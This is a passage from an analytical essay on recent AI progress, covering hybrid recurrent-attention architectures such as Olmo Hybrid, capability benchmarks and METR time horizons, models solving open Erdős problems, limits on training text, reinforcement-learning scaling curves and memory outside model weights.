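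Patel and his co-author argue that this measure leaves out the main benefit of research on models. Much of that work stopped large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which let developers use computing power that would otherwise have been wasted. Patel and his co-author scored their models on fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and they expect data quality to matter less for larger models, which have room to store poor text along with good.

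Mixture-of-experts models may be the main exception. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a 7-fold efficiency gain at 10²² operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but the gain grows with scale in both. If either is right, the constant factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues used is too low, and the transformer has had one important architectural improvement since 2017. Mixture-of-experts models save computation but need more memory, because a computer still has to store the experts it isn't using.

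### A hybrid trained on six trillion tokens

Olmo Hybrid is the best public test of a different kind of layer. Merrill and colleagues replaced three of every four attention layers in the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 design with Gated DeltaNet layers, the recurrent layers that can perform swaps. The hybrid has 7.0 billion weights to Olmo 3's 6.8 billion. It was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, at about the same speed as Olmo 3.

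It reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, with 49 per cent fewer. Since processing a token takes about the same compute in both models, these are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2. The 1.5 is the fairer comparison with the transformer's 7.9 and 29, because those figures also refer to loss.

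The two models' scores differed much more on some subjects than on others:

| Test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, after midtraining | Hybrid, after midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Science and technology questions | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| MMLU Pro, a harder exam | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| Coding | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
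| LBPP, a separate coding test | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |

The hybrid did clearly better on exams of general knowledge, but in coding it was behind after pretraining and roughly level after midtraining. The theory gives the most reason to expect an advantage in coding, because following a program means tracking its variables.

The hybrid also did well on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine details in a long text. At 64,000 tokens it scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, but Merrill and colleagues had prepared the two models for long texts in different ways. When both were prepared the same way, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the architecture accounts for about 6 of the 14 points. At 4,000 tokens Olmo 3 was slightly ahead.

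The comparison also depends on which layers the recurrent ones replaced. In Olmo 3, three quarters of the attention layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, and Merrill and colleagues replaced these with recurrent layers. The hybrid therefore beat a transformer that already had limited long-range attention to save memory. A transformer with full attention in every layer might have done better.

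Later training brought mixed results. The researchers applied part of Olmo 3's post-training to the hybrid with almost no changes. After the last step, preference tuning, the hybrid was 4.5 points ahead of Olmo 3 on MMLU but 6.7 behind on a set of competition mathematics problems and 13.4 behind on AIME 2024. They call this a preliminary investigation, and the recipe had been designed for Olmo 3. They also found that the hybrid's scores fell sharply unless they turned off certain optimisations in the software that runs the model. Engineers have spent years adapting their tools to transformers, which puts new architectures at a disadvantage.

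Compute-equivalent gain leaves out the compute used to run a model, and hybrids save more there. For reinforcement learning with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues projected that Olmo 3 would need 73,800 processor-hours and the hybrid 44,200, or 58,900 in a slower but more reliable software mode.

### Constant factor or growing gain

One pair of large models can't show whether the hybrid's advantage grows. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained transformers, purely recurrent models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights, each with five amounts of data, and fitted

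L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to the results. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The exponents did not differ measurably between architectures. With both fixed at 0.22, the only clear difference was in B, the cost of limited data, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If nothing else differs, the hybrid needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times fewer tokens.

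The hybrid's gain seems to be a constant factor, whereas the transformer's gain over the LSTM grew with scale. When the exponents are allowed to vary, the fit projects savings that rise from 1.3 times at 1 billion weights to 1.9 times at 70 billion, but this is uncertain. At 10²² operations, the projected difference in loss is 0.042, with an interval that includes zero. The same method was off by about 0.03 in predicting the loss of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, an error nearly as large as the difference it is meant to detect.

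In other comparisons, more training data and computing power helped more than better layers. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 8B, an ordinary transformer, on 36 trillion tokens, with nearly seven times as much computation as Olmo Hybrid used. Qwen scored 67.2 in mathematics and 46.2 in coding, compared with 55.1 and 32.4 for Olmo Hybrid.

### Why expressivity might improve scaling

Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation, based on an existing theory of scaling laws, for why a layer that can swap two items should help a model answer questions about history. In that theory, language consists of a huge number of separate tasks whose frequencies follow a power law, with some common and most rare. A model learns a task once it has seen T relevant tokens, and its loss on that task then drops suddenly. The many drops add up to a smooth curve.

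They then assume that a share ε of the tasks is beyond what the architecture can compute exactly. A model can still learn a task of this kind by memorising the answers for common inputs, but it needs more examples, T′ instead of T. If it ends up with the same loss either way, the cost of limited data is

B ∝ (1 − ε) T^β + ε T′^β

Suppose one task in ten needs 100 times as many examples. With β at 0.22, B rises by about 18 per cent, and the model needs about twice as much data to reach the same loss. A modest share of such tasks would be enough to explain the hybrid's advantage. The formula also leaves the exponent unchanged, which matches the experiments.

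Their own results give this account mixed support. Mamba-2, a recurrent layer that cannot swap items, did worse than Gated DeltaNet in hybrids of every size, as the theory predicts. But Gated DeltaNet did just as well on ordinary language without negative eigenvalues, the one feature the theorems single out, even though it cannot swap items without them. At 1 billion weights, the average error on their test suite was 0.669 bits per byte with negative eigenvalues, 0.667 without them and 0.682 for the transformer.

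Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that the simpler version may still be able to compute some things a transformer cannot, or that Gated DeltaNet helps for another reason, such as more stable training. So there is good evidence that the hybrid learns faster, but much weaker evidence that expressivity is the cause.

### The layers in open-weight models

Several companies that release their models' weights have adopted hybrids. Besides Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 from Alibaba, Merrill and colleagues list models from Moonshot AI and Nvidia. The table compares some of these designs with MiniMax M2, which kept attention in every layer.

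| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Weights in total | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI) | 75% | 25% | 48 billion | 3 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 85% | 15% | 30 billion | 3 billion |
| Nemotron-H (Nvidia) | 92% | 8% | 8 billion | All |
| MiniMax M2 | None | 100% | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion |

Nvidia's recurrent layers use Mamba-2. Kimi Linear's attention layers use a 2024 DeepSeek design that stores keys and values in compressed form. Three of the four models in the table are also mixtures of experts. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, describes M2 as a 62-layer transformer, and by his figures each token uses about 4 per cent of the model's weights.

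MiniMax is the main counterexample to the move towards hybrids, because its earlier models used linear attention in most layers but its M2 model returned to full attention. In October 2025 the company explained that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it reliably beats full attention in a real industrial system (MiniMax, 2025). Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that he could argue all afternoon for or against efficient attention, but that the real question was whether to build it.

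VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* gives a more specific reason. In MiniMax's tests, forms of attention that use less compute badly damaged multi-hop reasoning, which requires a model to connect several clues from different parts of a long document. Eitan and colleagues proved that this kind of question is resource-intensive for a single hybrid block. MiniMax's result doesn't contradict Olmo Hybrid's RULER scores, because MiniMax's baseline used full attention in every layer.

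MiniMax had written that it was still working on efficient attention, though some readers took its post as proof that the approach had failed. tscholak, who works on hybrid models, replied in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) that MiniMax had not said this. According to SemiAnalysis, a later model, M2.7, kept full attention. But VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that MiniMax was moving to sparse attention for its M3 model. In sparse attention, each token attends to only a selected part of the earlier text, which saves computation without compressing the whole text into a fixed-size state.

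### DeepSeek's lookup memory

DeepSeek's *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) proposes adding a module, Engram, that looks up phrases such as "Eiffel Tower" in a table. In an ordinary transformer, the layers have to compute from the separate tokens that the phrase names a building, and they repeat that work every time it appears.

At each position, Engram first merges tokens that mean the same thing, such as capitalised and uncapitalised forms of a word. It then takes short sequences that end at the current token, such as the last two tokens and the last three. There are too many possible sequences to give each its own row in a table, so a hash function (a fixed formula) turns each sequence into a row number. Unrelated sequences will sometimes share a row, so Engram uses several hash functions with separate tables and joins the results, because sequences that share a row in one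 table will rarely share a row in all of them.

The retrieved vector is the same in every context, even though the same words can have different meanings. "Apple" followed by "store", for example, could refer to a technology company or to a place for keeping fruit. *Memory Grafting* (2026) explains that Engram compares the vector with the model's current internal state and uses the result to set how much of the vector to let through.

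*Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) gives an example of a model with the Engram module in only 2 of its 36 layers, just before attention. Because the tokens alone determine which table rows the module uses, a computer can fetch those rows before the layer needs them. The tables can therefore be very large and stored in cheaper memory than the processor's own. Like a mixture of experts, the module adds weights without adding much computation per token.

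Engram is a memory in a narrow sense. Training sets the values in its tables along with the rest of the weights, so it can store more information from the training text, but it can't store anything from later conversations.

### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the number of weights in their leading models or a full description of the layers. Ho and colleagues could report only a rumour that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. Prices, speeds and context windows are public, but models with different architectures could match on all three. A company may have found an architectural change worth much more than a factor of 2 and kept it secret, and the public experiments would not show it. Amodei left architecture off his list of what drives progress, but this is weak evidence against such a discovery because he has a commercial reason not to describe his company's methods.

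## What scaling has delivered, and how far data limits it

Outsiders can test what closed models do without knowing how they are built. Those tests show rapid improvement up to November 2026, but they provide much less evidence about which part of training caused it.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

A single test is a poor way to track progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many tests (37, by the count in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Earlier editions of the index gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's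 Claude Fable 5.2, above the trend for reasoning models that preceded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in the index's statistical method, so small differences between editions mean little.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures of progress. On three of them, models that reason at length before answering started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

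To measure progress, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also done and estimates a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *METR time horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives METR's original estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that METR's November update has the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

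This measure has a ceiling, because a horizon can only be estimated from tasks that the model sometimes fails. By May 2026 the best models were failing so few that METR called any reading above 16 hours unreliable. The update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still warn in their full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They also added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

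Progress looks less dramatic in everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks unaided:

| Human time the task needs | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents failed more than half of the tasks that take a person a few hours, whereas METR puts the task length for a similar success rate at a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that METR's horizon badly overstates what models can do at work. He adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would suggest. He is right about the level, but the table supports METR more on growth. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in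 October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could manage at the March success rate had more than doubled in seven months. On METR's current trend, it would have nearly quadrupled.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmarks measure the finished product, but in November 2026 OpenAI also published a measure of pretraining alone, which large companies rarely disclose. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's base models on code from its own codebase that they had not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model behind OpenAI's recent results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 per cent.

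Most of that gain is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model, and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, but takes about one at the new rate.

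Raschka (2026) takes the data as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. His conclusion fits 2026 better than earlier years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from longer reasoning. Todd notes that Epoch dates the faster trend in its index to early 2024, just when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. On this evidence, they were roughly right about pretraining at OpenAI but wrong to expect progress to stop.

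The chart may not compare models consistently, because OpenAI changed its tokeniser after GPT-4 and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. If the new tokeniser splits code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the flat stretch understates the real improvement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since the test set is small. The measure also excludes any gains from written reasoning. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, but does not say how much each contributed.

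### Models on unsolved problems

A model that does well on an exam may have seen something similar in training. Unsolved problems are a harder test, though they can also mislead. In October 2025 a vice president of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about.

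Bloom has since helped to build a test that rules this out. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Each had to be worth a paper in a good journal if a person solved it. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. It has no internet access, but it can use a library of papers dated up to 2022, and it has up to 72 hours and $300 per problem. Since nobody had solved any of the problems, no solution could have been in the training data.

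Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, one with a counterexample and one with a proof. Each solution took about 15 hours and cost more than $200. Two Claude models and two older OpenAI models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved the original two every time it tried, but two of the later three only once each in three attempts. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed.

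These scores probably understate what models can prove, because writing a proof in Lean is a large task in itself. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem in an 18-page argument, the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

OpenAI's own results are far more numerous and harder to assess. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an early version of Astra, each with a Lean proof. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts from an unnamed model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced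 a publishable result for about one in eleven problems.

Mathematicians have not yet worked through these papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some errors, possibly serious ones, among the rest. A Lean proof shows only that the formal statement is true, so someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. Some papers are also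 almost unreadable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who would have thrown one "straight into the bin".

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) provides some independent confirmation. People and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems in Epoch's set by 29 October, and the report credits many of these solutions to OpenAI's release. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a proof in Lean. That would outweigh everything else here, but other mathematicians need to confirm it first.

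The two problems from the fixed-budget run alone are enough to refute the claim that a model can only return what people have written. The proofs probably recombine known techniques, as most human proofs do, but that need not limit a model much. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques solved other important problems.

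The results are weaker evidence on whether reinforcement learning only reweights what the base model can already do. Testing that would require giving the base model the same problems and a huge number of attempts, as in the pass@k studies, and nobody has published such a test for these models. Pachocki describes pretraining as the source of new abilities and reinforcement learning as one of several ways to draw them out. He says the breakthroughs in mathematics began when OpenAI moved to the base model with a loss of 0.76. This is close to the sceptics' view of reinforcement learning, but he still expects rapid progress because he expects pretraining to keep improving.

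### Why the cause is hard to identify

According to Epoch, progress sped up within the same few months that developers began using more reinforcement learning, models began writing out their reasoning, and companies began using more computing power for each answer. Tools also matter. In the Erdős test, the model could run programs, use algebra software, hand work to copies of itself and keep notes in a persistent memory, so even this carefully controlled result reflects both the model and its harness.

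Individual releases are no easier to explain. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump in ability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. One explanation is a research advance, which Anthropic declined to describe because the details were sensitive. Another is a larger pretraining run. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that the run used about 10²⁷ operations, but that is roughly in line with the long-running growth in training compute.

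METR had much better access when it spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. METR's rough guess is that 80 per cent of it came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

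If METR is right, the acceleration at Anthropic came from better methods rather than from buying chips faster. The public cannot tell whether those methods included new layers, better data or better reinforcement learning. So the record is good evidence that progress has continued, but weak evidence that scale or any other particular ingredient caused it. It does count against the prediction that progress would stop unless there was a visible break from present models.

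### The supply of text

More pretraining normally requires more text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues predicted in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that developers would use up high-quality text by about 2026. Their revised forecast is that, if trends continue, the largest training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers "overtrain" by training a smaller model on extra text to make it cheaper to run.

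Epoch put the stock at about 300 trillion tokens when it published the revision, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 8B on 36 trillion, about an eighth of the central estimate. Under the Chinchilla rule, training text should grow with the square root of computing power, so a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would use about 70 times as much computation. That leaves room for several more years of growth at most, unless developers find other data or get more out of the data they have.

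The limited supply of data has not visibly slowed AI developers so far. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before, and METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a lack of data would slow progress substantially in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. One reason may be synthetic data, which can add to the supply when developers check it.

### People learn from much less

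Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on child-sized datasets, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Qwen 3 8B was trained on several hundred thousand times as much text.

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers poor generalization the central weakness of current models. In the November 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who excels at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice but does not become a good programmer in general. He thinks companies contribute to this by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on.

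Amodei answers this kind of argument by saying that pretraining does some of the work evolution did for people. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have prepared us to see and move, but points out that our ancestors did not write software. People still learn to program from far fewer examples than a model needs, which he takes as a sign that they simply have "better machine learning, period" (quoted in Calcalist). This answers the strongest version of the evolutionary explanation well, but it does not rule out that evolution gave people general habits of learning that also help with new subjects.

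His claim is about both how much data a learner needs and how far its skills carry over. The gap in data is plain. METR's results partly support him on how far skills carry over, since models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at tasks with checkable answers. But it is hard to compare models that do well in many fields of mathematics to a student who can only win programming contests.

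Sutskever also predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Present methods have done better in the year since then than this suggests. But companies changed their methods as well as their scale, so this is not a clean test of his prediction. Solving an open problem also does not show how efficiently the model learned the mathematics.

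### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Models need so much data partly because of how developers train them. When text was plentiful, developers had little reason to study how to train with less of it. Kim and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss can go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

The obvious approach is to train a larger model and show it the same text repeatedly. Eventually this makes the model worse, because it memorises the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. The researchers found that a much stronger penalty on large weights, about 30 times the usual setting, prevents this. With the penalty, the loss fell steadily as models grew:

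L(N) = E + A/Nᵅ

N is the number of weights, and E is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach if trained on the same text. Comparing methods by E shows how much each could extract from the data with unlimited computation.

They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model makes somewhat different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them. This lowered E further than making one model larger did. With 200 million tokens, the best combination of methods did as well as the standard recipe would with 5.17 times as much text. They could also train one model, an eighth of the ensemble's size, to imitate the ensemble and keep 83 per cent of the benefit, so a deployed system need not run all the models.

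If the gain held for the largest models, it would have the same effect as multiplying the world's text by five. By the square-root rule, training compute could then grow another 27-fold before text ran short. But 200 million tokens is a very small dataset by current standards. The researchers predict from their scaling curves that the improvement persists with more data, but Qwen's training set is more than 100,000 times larger, and the prediction has to hold across that whole range.

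Changing what the model predicts may also help. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of only the next one, so it can practice on different missing words each time it sees the same text. Jinjie Ni and colleagues reported in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) that such a model, trained for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, overtook an ordinary next-word model trained on the same data for the same number of passes. This method uses a great deal of computation to save data, so it makes sense only when text is scarcer than computation.

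A fivefold improvement in data efficiency closes only about an eighth of the gap with children on a logarithmic scale, because the full gap is a factor of several hundred thousand. The improvement does show that standard training wastes a good deal of its data, and that reducing some of this waste requires neither a new architecture nor a memory system.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and checkers rather than more human text, so it offers another way to spend computing power when text is short. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to predict what that spending buys. Pretraining loss follows a power law, but they found that the share of problems a model solves during reinforcement learning fits an S-shaped curve better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that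 has since added their work, writes it as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the amount of computation used, and A is the upper limit that the rate approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 60, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 processor-hours. After 10,000 hours it solves 40 per cent. Ten times as much computation brings it to 56 per cent, and a hundred times as much brings it to just under 60. The curve flattens soon after the midpoint, with 90 per cent of the gain reached by 9^(1/B) times C_mid, which here is 90,000 hours.

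The ceiling applies to one model trained with one recipe, and reinforcement learning can reach a higher one with a better starting model. In experiments that used more than 400,000 processor-hours, a large mixture-of-experts model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match the final result of an 8-billion-weight model, and then passed it. The measurements used new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so they can't be used to test Sutskever's complaint, which is about performance on other kinds of problems.

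Many training runs never reach the flat part. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau appears only late, and that before it a simpler formula works about as well:

R(C) = R₀ + b log(C/C_ref)

C_ref is a reference amount of computation, and R₀ here is the success rate at that amount. Each doubling of computation adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the example above, a doubling near the midpoint adds about 7. The rule can't hold over many doublings, since nine of that size would raise the success rate from 40 per cent to more than 100. In mathematics it gave reliable predictions up to about twice the computation used to fit it, but its predictions for coding and planning were less consistent. Extrapolating reinforcement learning by a factor of a hundred goes well outside the tested range.

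Limits on computing power could also cause a slowdown. A company that uses 1 per cent of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold with little effect on its total use. One that already uses half can only double it, even if it stops everything else. *METR time horizons* predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Sutskever said in 2025 that companies were perhaps already using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he was relying on Twitter posts. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but OpenAI's pretraining also began to improve much faster in 2026, which could be hiding smaller returns from reinforcement learning.

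## Memory kept outside the weights

More training before release changes the information stored in a model's weights. If the weights stay fixed after release, anything the model learns later has to be stored in the context window, or in files and databases that software copies into the window.

### The cost of keeping every token

An attention layer keeps the key and value of every token it has processed. Consider a layer with 32 heads (units that attend separately), whose keys and values each contain 128 numbers. For every token it stores

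2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 numbers

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. At two bytes a number, this comes to 16 KiB per token. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the layer needs

16 KiB × 32,768 = 512 MiB

The memory needed grows in proportion to the length of the text. At 1 million tokens, the layer stores about 15 GiB, and a model with 32 such layers stores about 490 GiB. By comparison, the weights of a model with 7 billion weights take up about 13 GiB.

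Developers can shrink the store. If each group of four heads shares one set of keys and values, the 512 MiB falls to 128 MiB. Developers can also restrict most layers to recent text, as in Olmo 3, or replace them with recurrent layers. But the store still grows with the length of the text as long as some layers attend to all of it.

### Why models do worse with long texts

Keeping every token doesn't guarantee that the model will find the right one. Softmax divides a fixed total among all the tokens in view, so a relevant token has to compete with more text as the window fills. Suppose its score is 8 higher than that of every other token. Its share of the attention is

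e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens. The share is 75 per cent with 1,000 tokens, 8 per cent with 32,768 and 0.3 per cent with a million. To get back to 75 per cent at a million tokens, the lead would have to grow from 8 to about 15. A model can learn leads of that size, so this is not a hard limit. But real texts also contain near misses, such as an earlier draft of the same clause or a second person with the same surname, and these compete much harder than random words.

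NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, shows the effect with questions that share almost no words with the passage that answers them. Of 13 models, 11 scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens as with short texts, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent. Newer models can handle much longer texts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent on a test of finding a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a million tokens, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5. But newer models don't always do better. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on a long-context reasoning test by the firm Artificial Analysis.

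### Retrieval, notes and summaries

Because windows are limited and long ones are unreliable, developers build other stores around the model.

| Store | What it keeps | Who decides | How the content returns | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Original passages | The developer, in advance | A search for similar text | The needed passage doesn't resemble the question |
| Notes and files | Whatever the model writes down | The model, as it works | The model or the software opens the file | The model left something out or recorded a mistake |
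| Summaries | A short version of earlier text | The model, when space runs low | It stays in the window | Details disappear |

In retrieval, software splits documents into passages and turns each into a vector, using a network that places texts with similar meanings close together. It does the same to the question, ranks the passages by

sim(q, d) = q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

and copies the best few into the window. Here q is the question's vector and d is a passage's. The method keeps the original wording and works with millions of pages. However, similarity is a poor guide to relevance. If a user mentions a peanut allergy in March and asks for a Thai recipe in October, passages about Thai food will probably rank above the allergy. Some questions also need two searches, because the first passage contains the name to look up in the second. An agent can run both, as long as it notices that it has to.

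A model's notes can be shorter and more useful than raw passages because it writes them while working on a particular task. But it has to choose what to record before it is clear what will matter. A wrong guess in the notes can also cause later errors, since a model that reads it may have no way to tell it from an established fact.

Summarising, which AI companies call compaction, replaces old text in the window with a condensed version. The model doesn't have to search for anything afterwards, but each further round of summarising loses more detail. If each round keeps 95 per cent of the details that will later matter, ten rounds keep about 60 per cent. Truncation is a cruder method that deletes the oldest text.

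### Memory benchmarks

LongMemEval, which Di Wu and colleagues published in 2024, has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. Some ask for a single fact, while others require the model to combine several chats, work out when something happened, notice that a detail has changed, or recognise that the user never gave the information. GPT-4o answered about 87 per cent correctly when given only the relevant chats, but 61 per cent when given the whole history of roughly 115,000 tokens. In early 2026 the software company Mastra reported 84 per cent for GPT-4o with a system that condenses chats into dated notes, and 95 per cent with the newer GPT-5 mini. If Mastra's own figures are right, the notes closed most of the gap between GPT-4o's two earlier scores without any change to its weights.

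MemoryAgentBench, from 2025, is stricter about storage because it feeds the agent a long text in pieces, each of which the agent must take in as it arrives. It tests whether agents can find details, learn a task from examples along the way, understand the text as a whole and replace outdated facts. Agents did worst at replacing outdated facts. The memory systems scored in single digits when an answer depended on a chain of facts, some of which had been updated.

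CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026, gives models all the information they need in the context window. Experts wrote 500 contexts of unfamiliar material, such as invented rules and manuals for unknown products, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Ten leading models solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. An answer counts only if it meets every item on a checklist, which lowers the scores, and much stronger models have come out since. Still, the results show that a model can fail to learn from text in its context window. People tend to group this problem with missing information under "memory", but a bigger store will not fix it.

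### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's third benchmark is the most informative case so far because ARC Prize has run the same model on it with two kinds of memory. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed memory, exploration, planning and working out goals among the abilities the new test would require.

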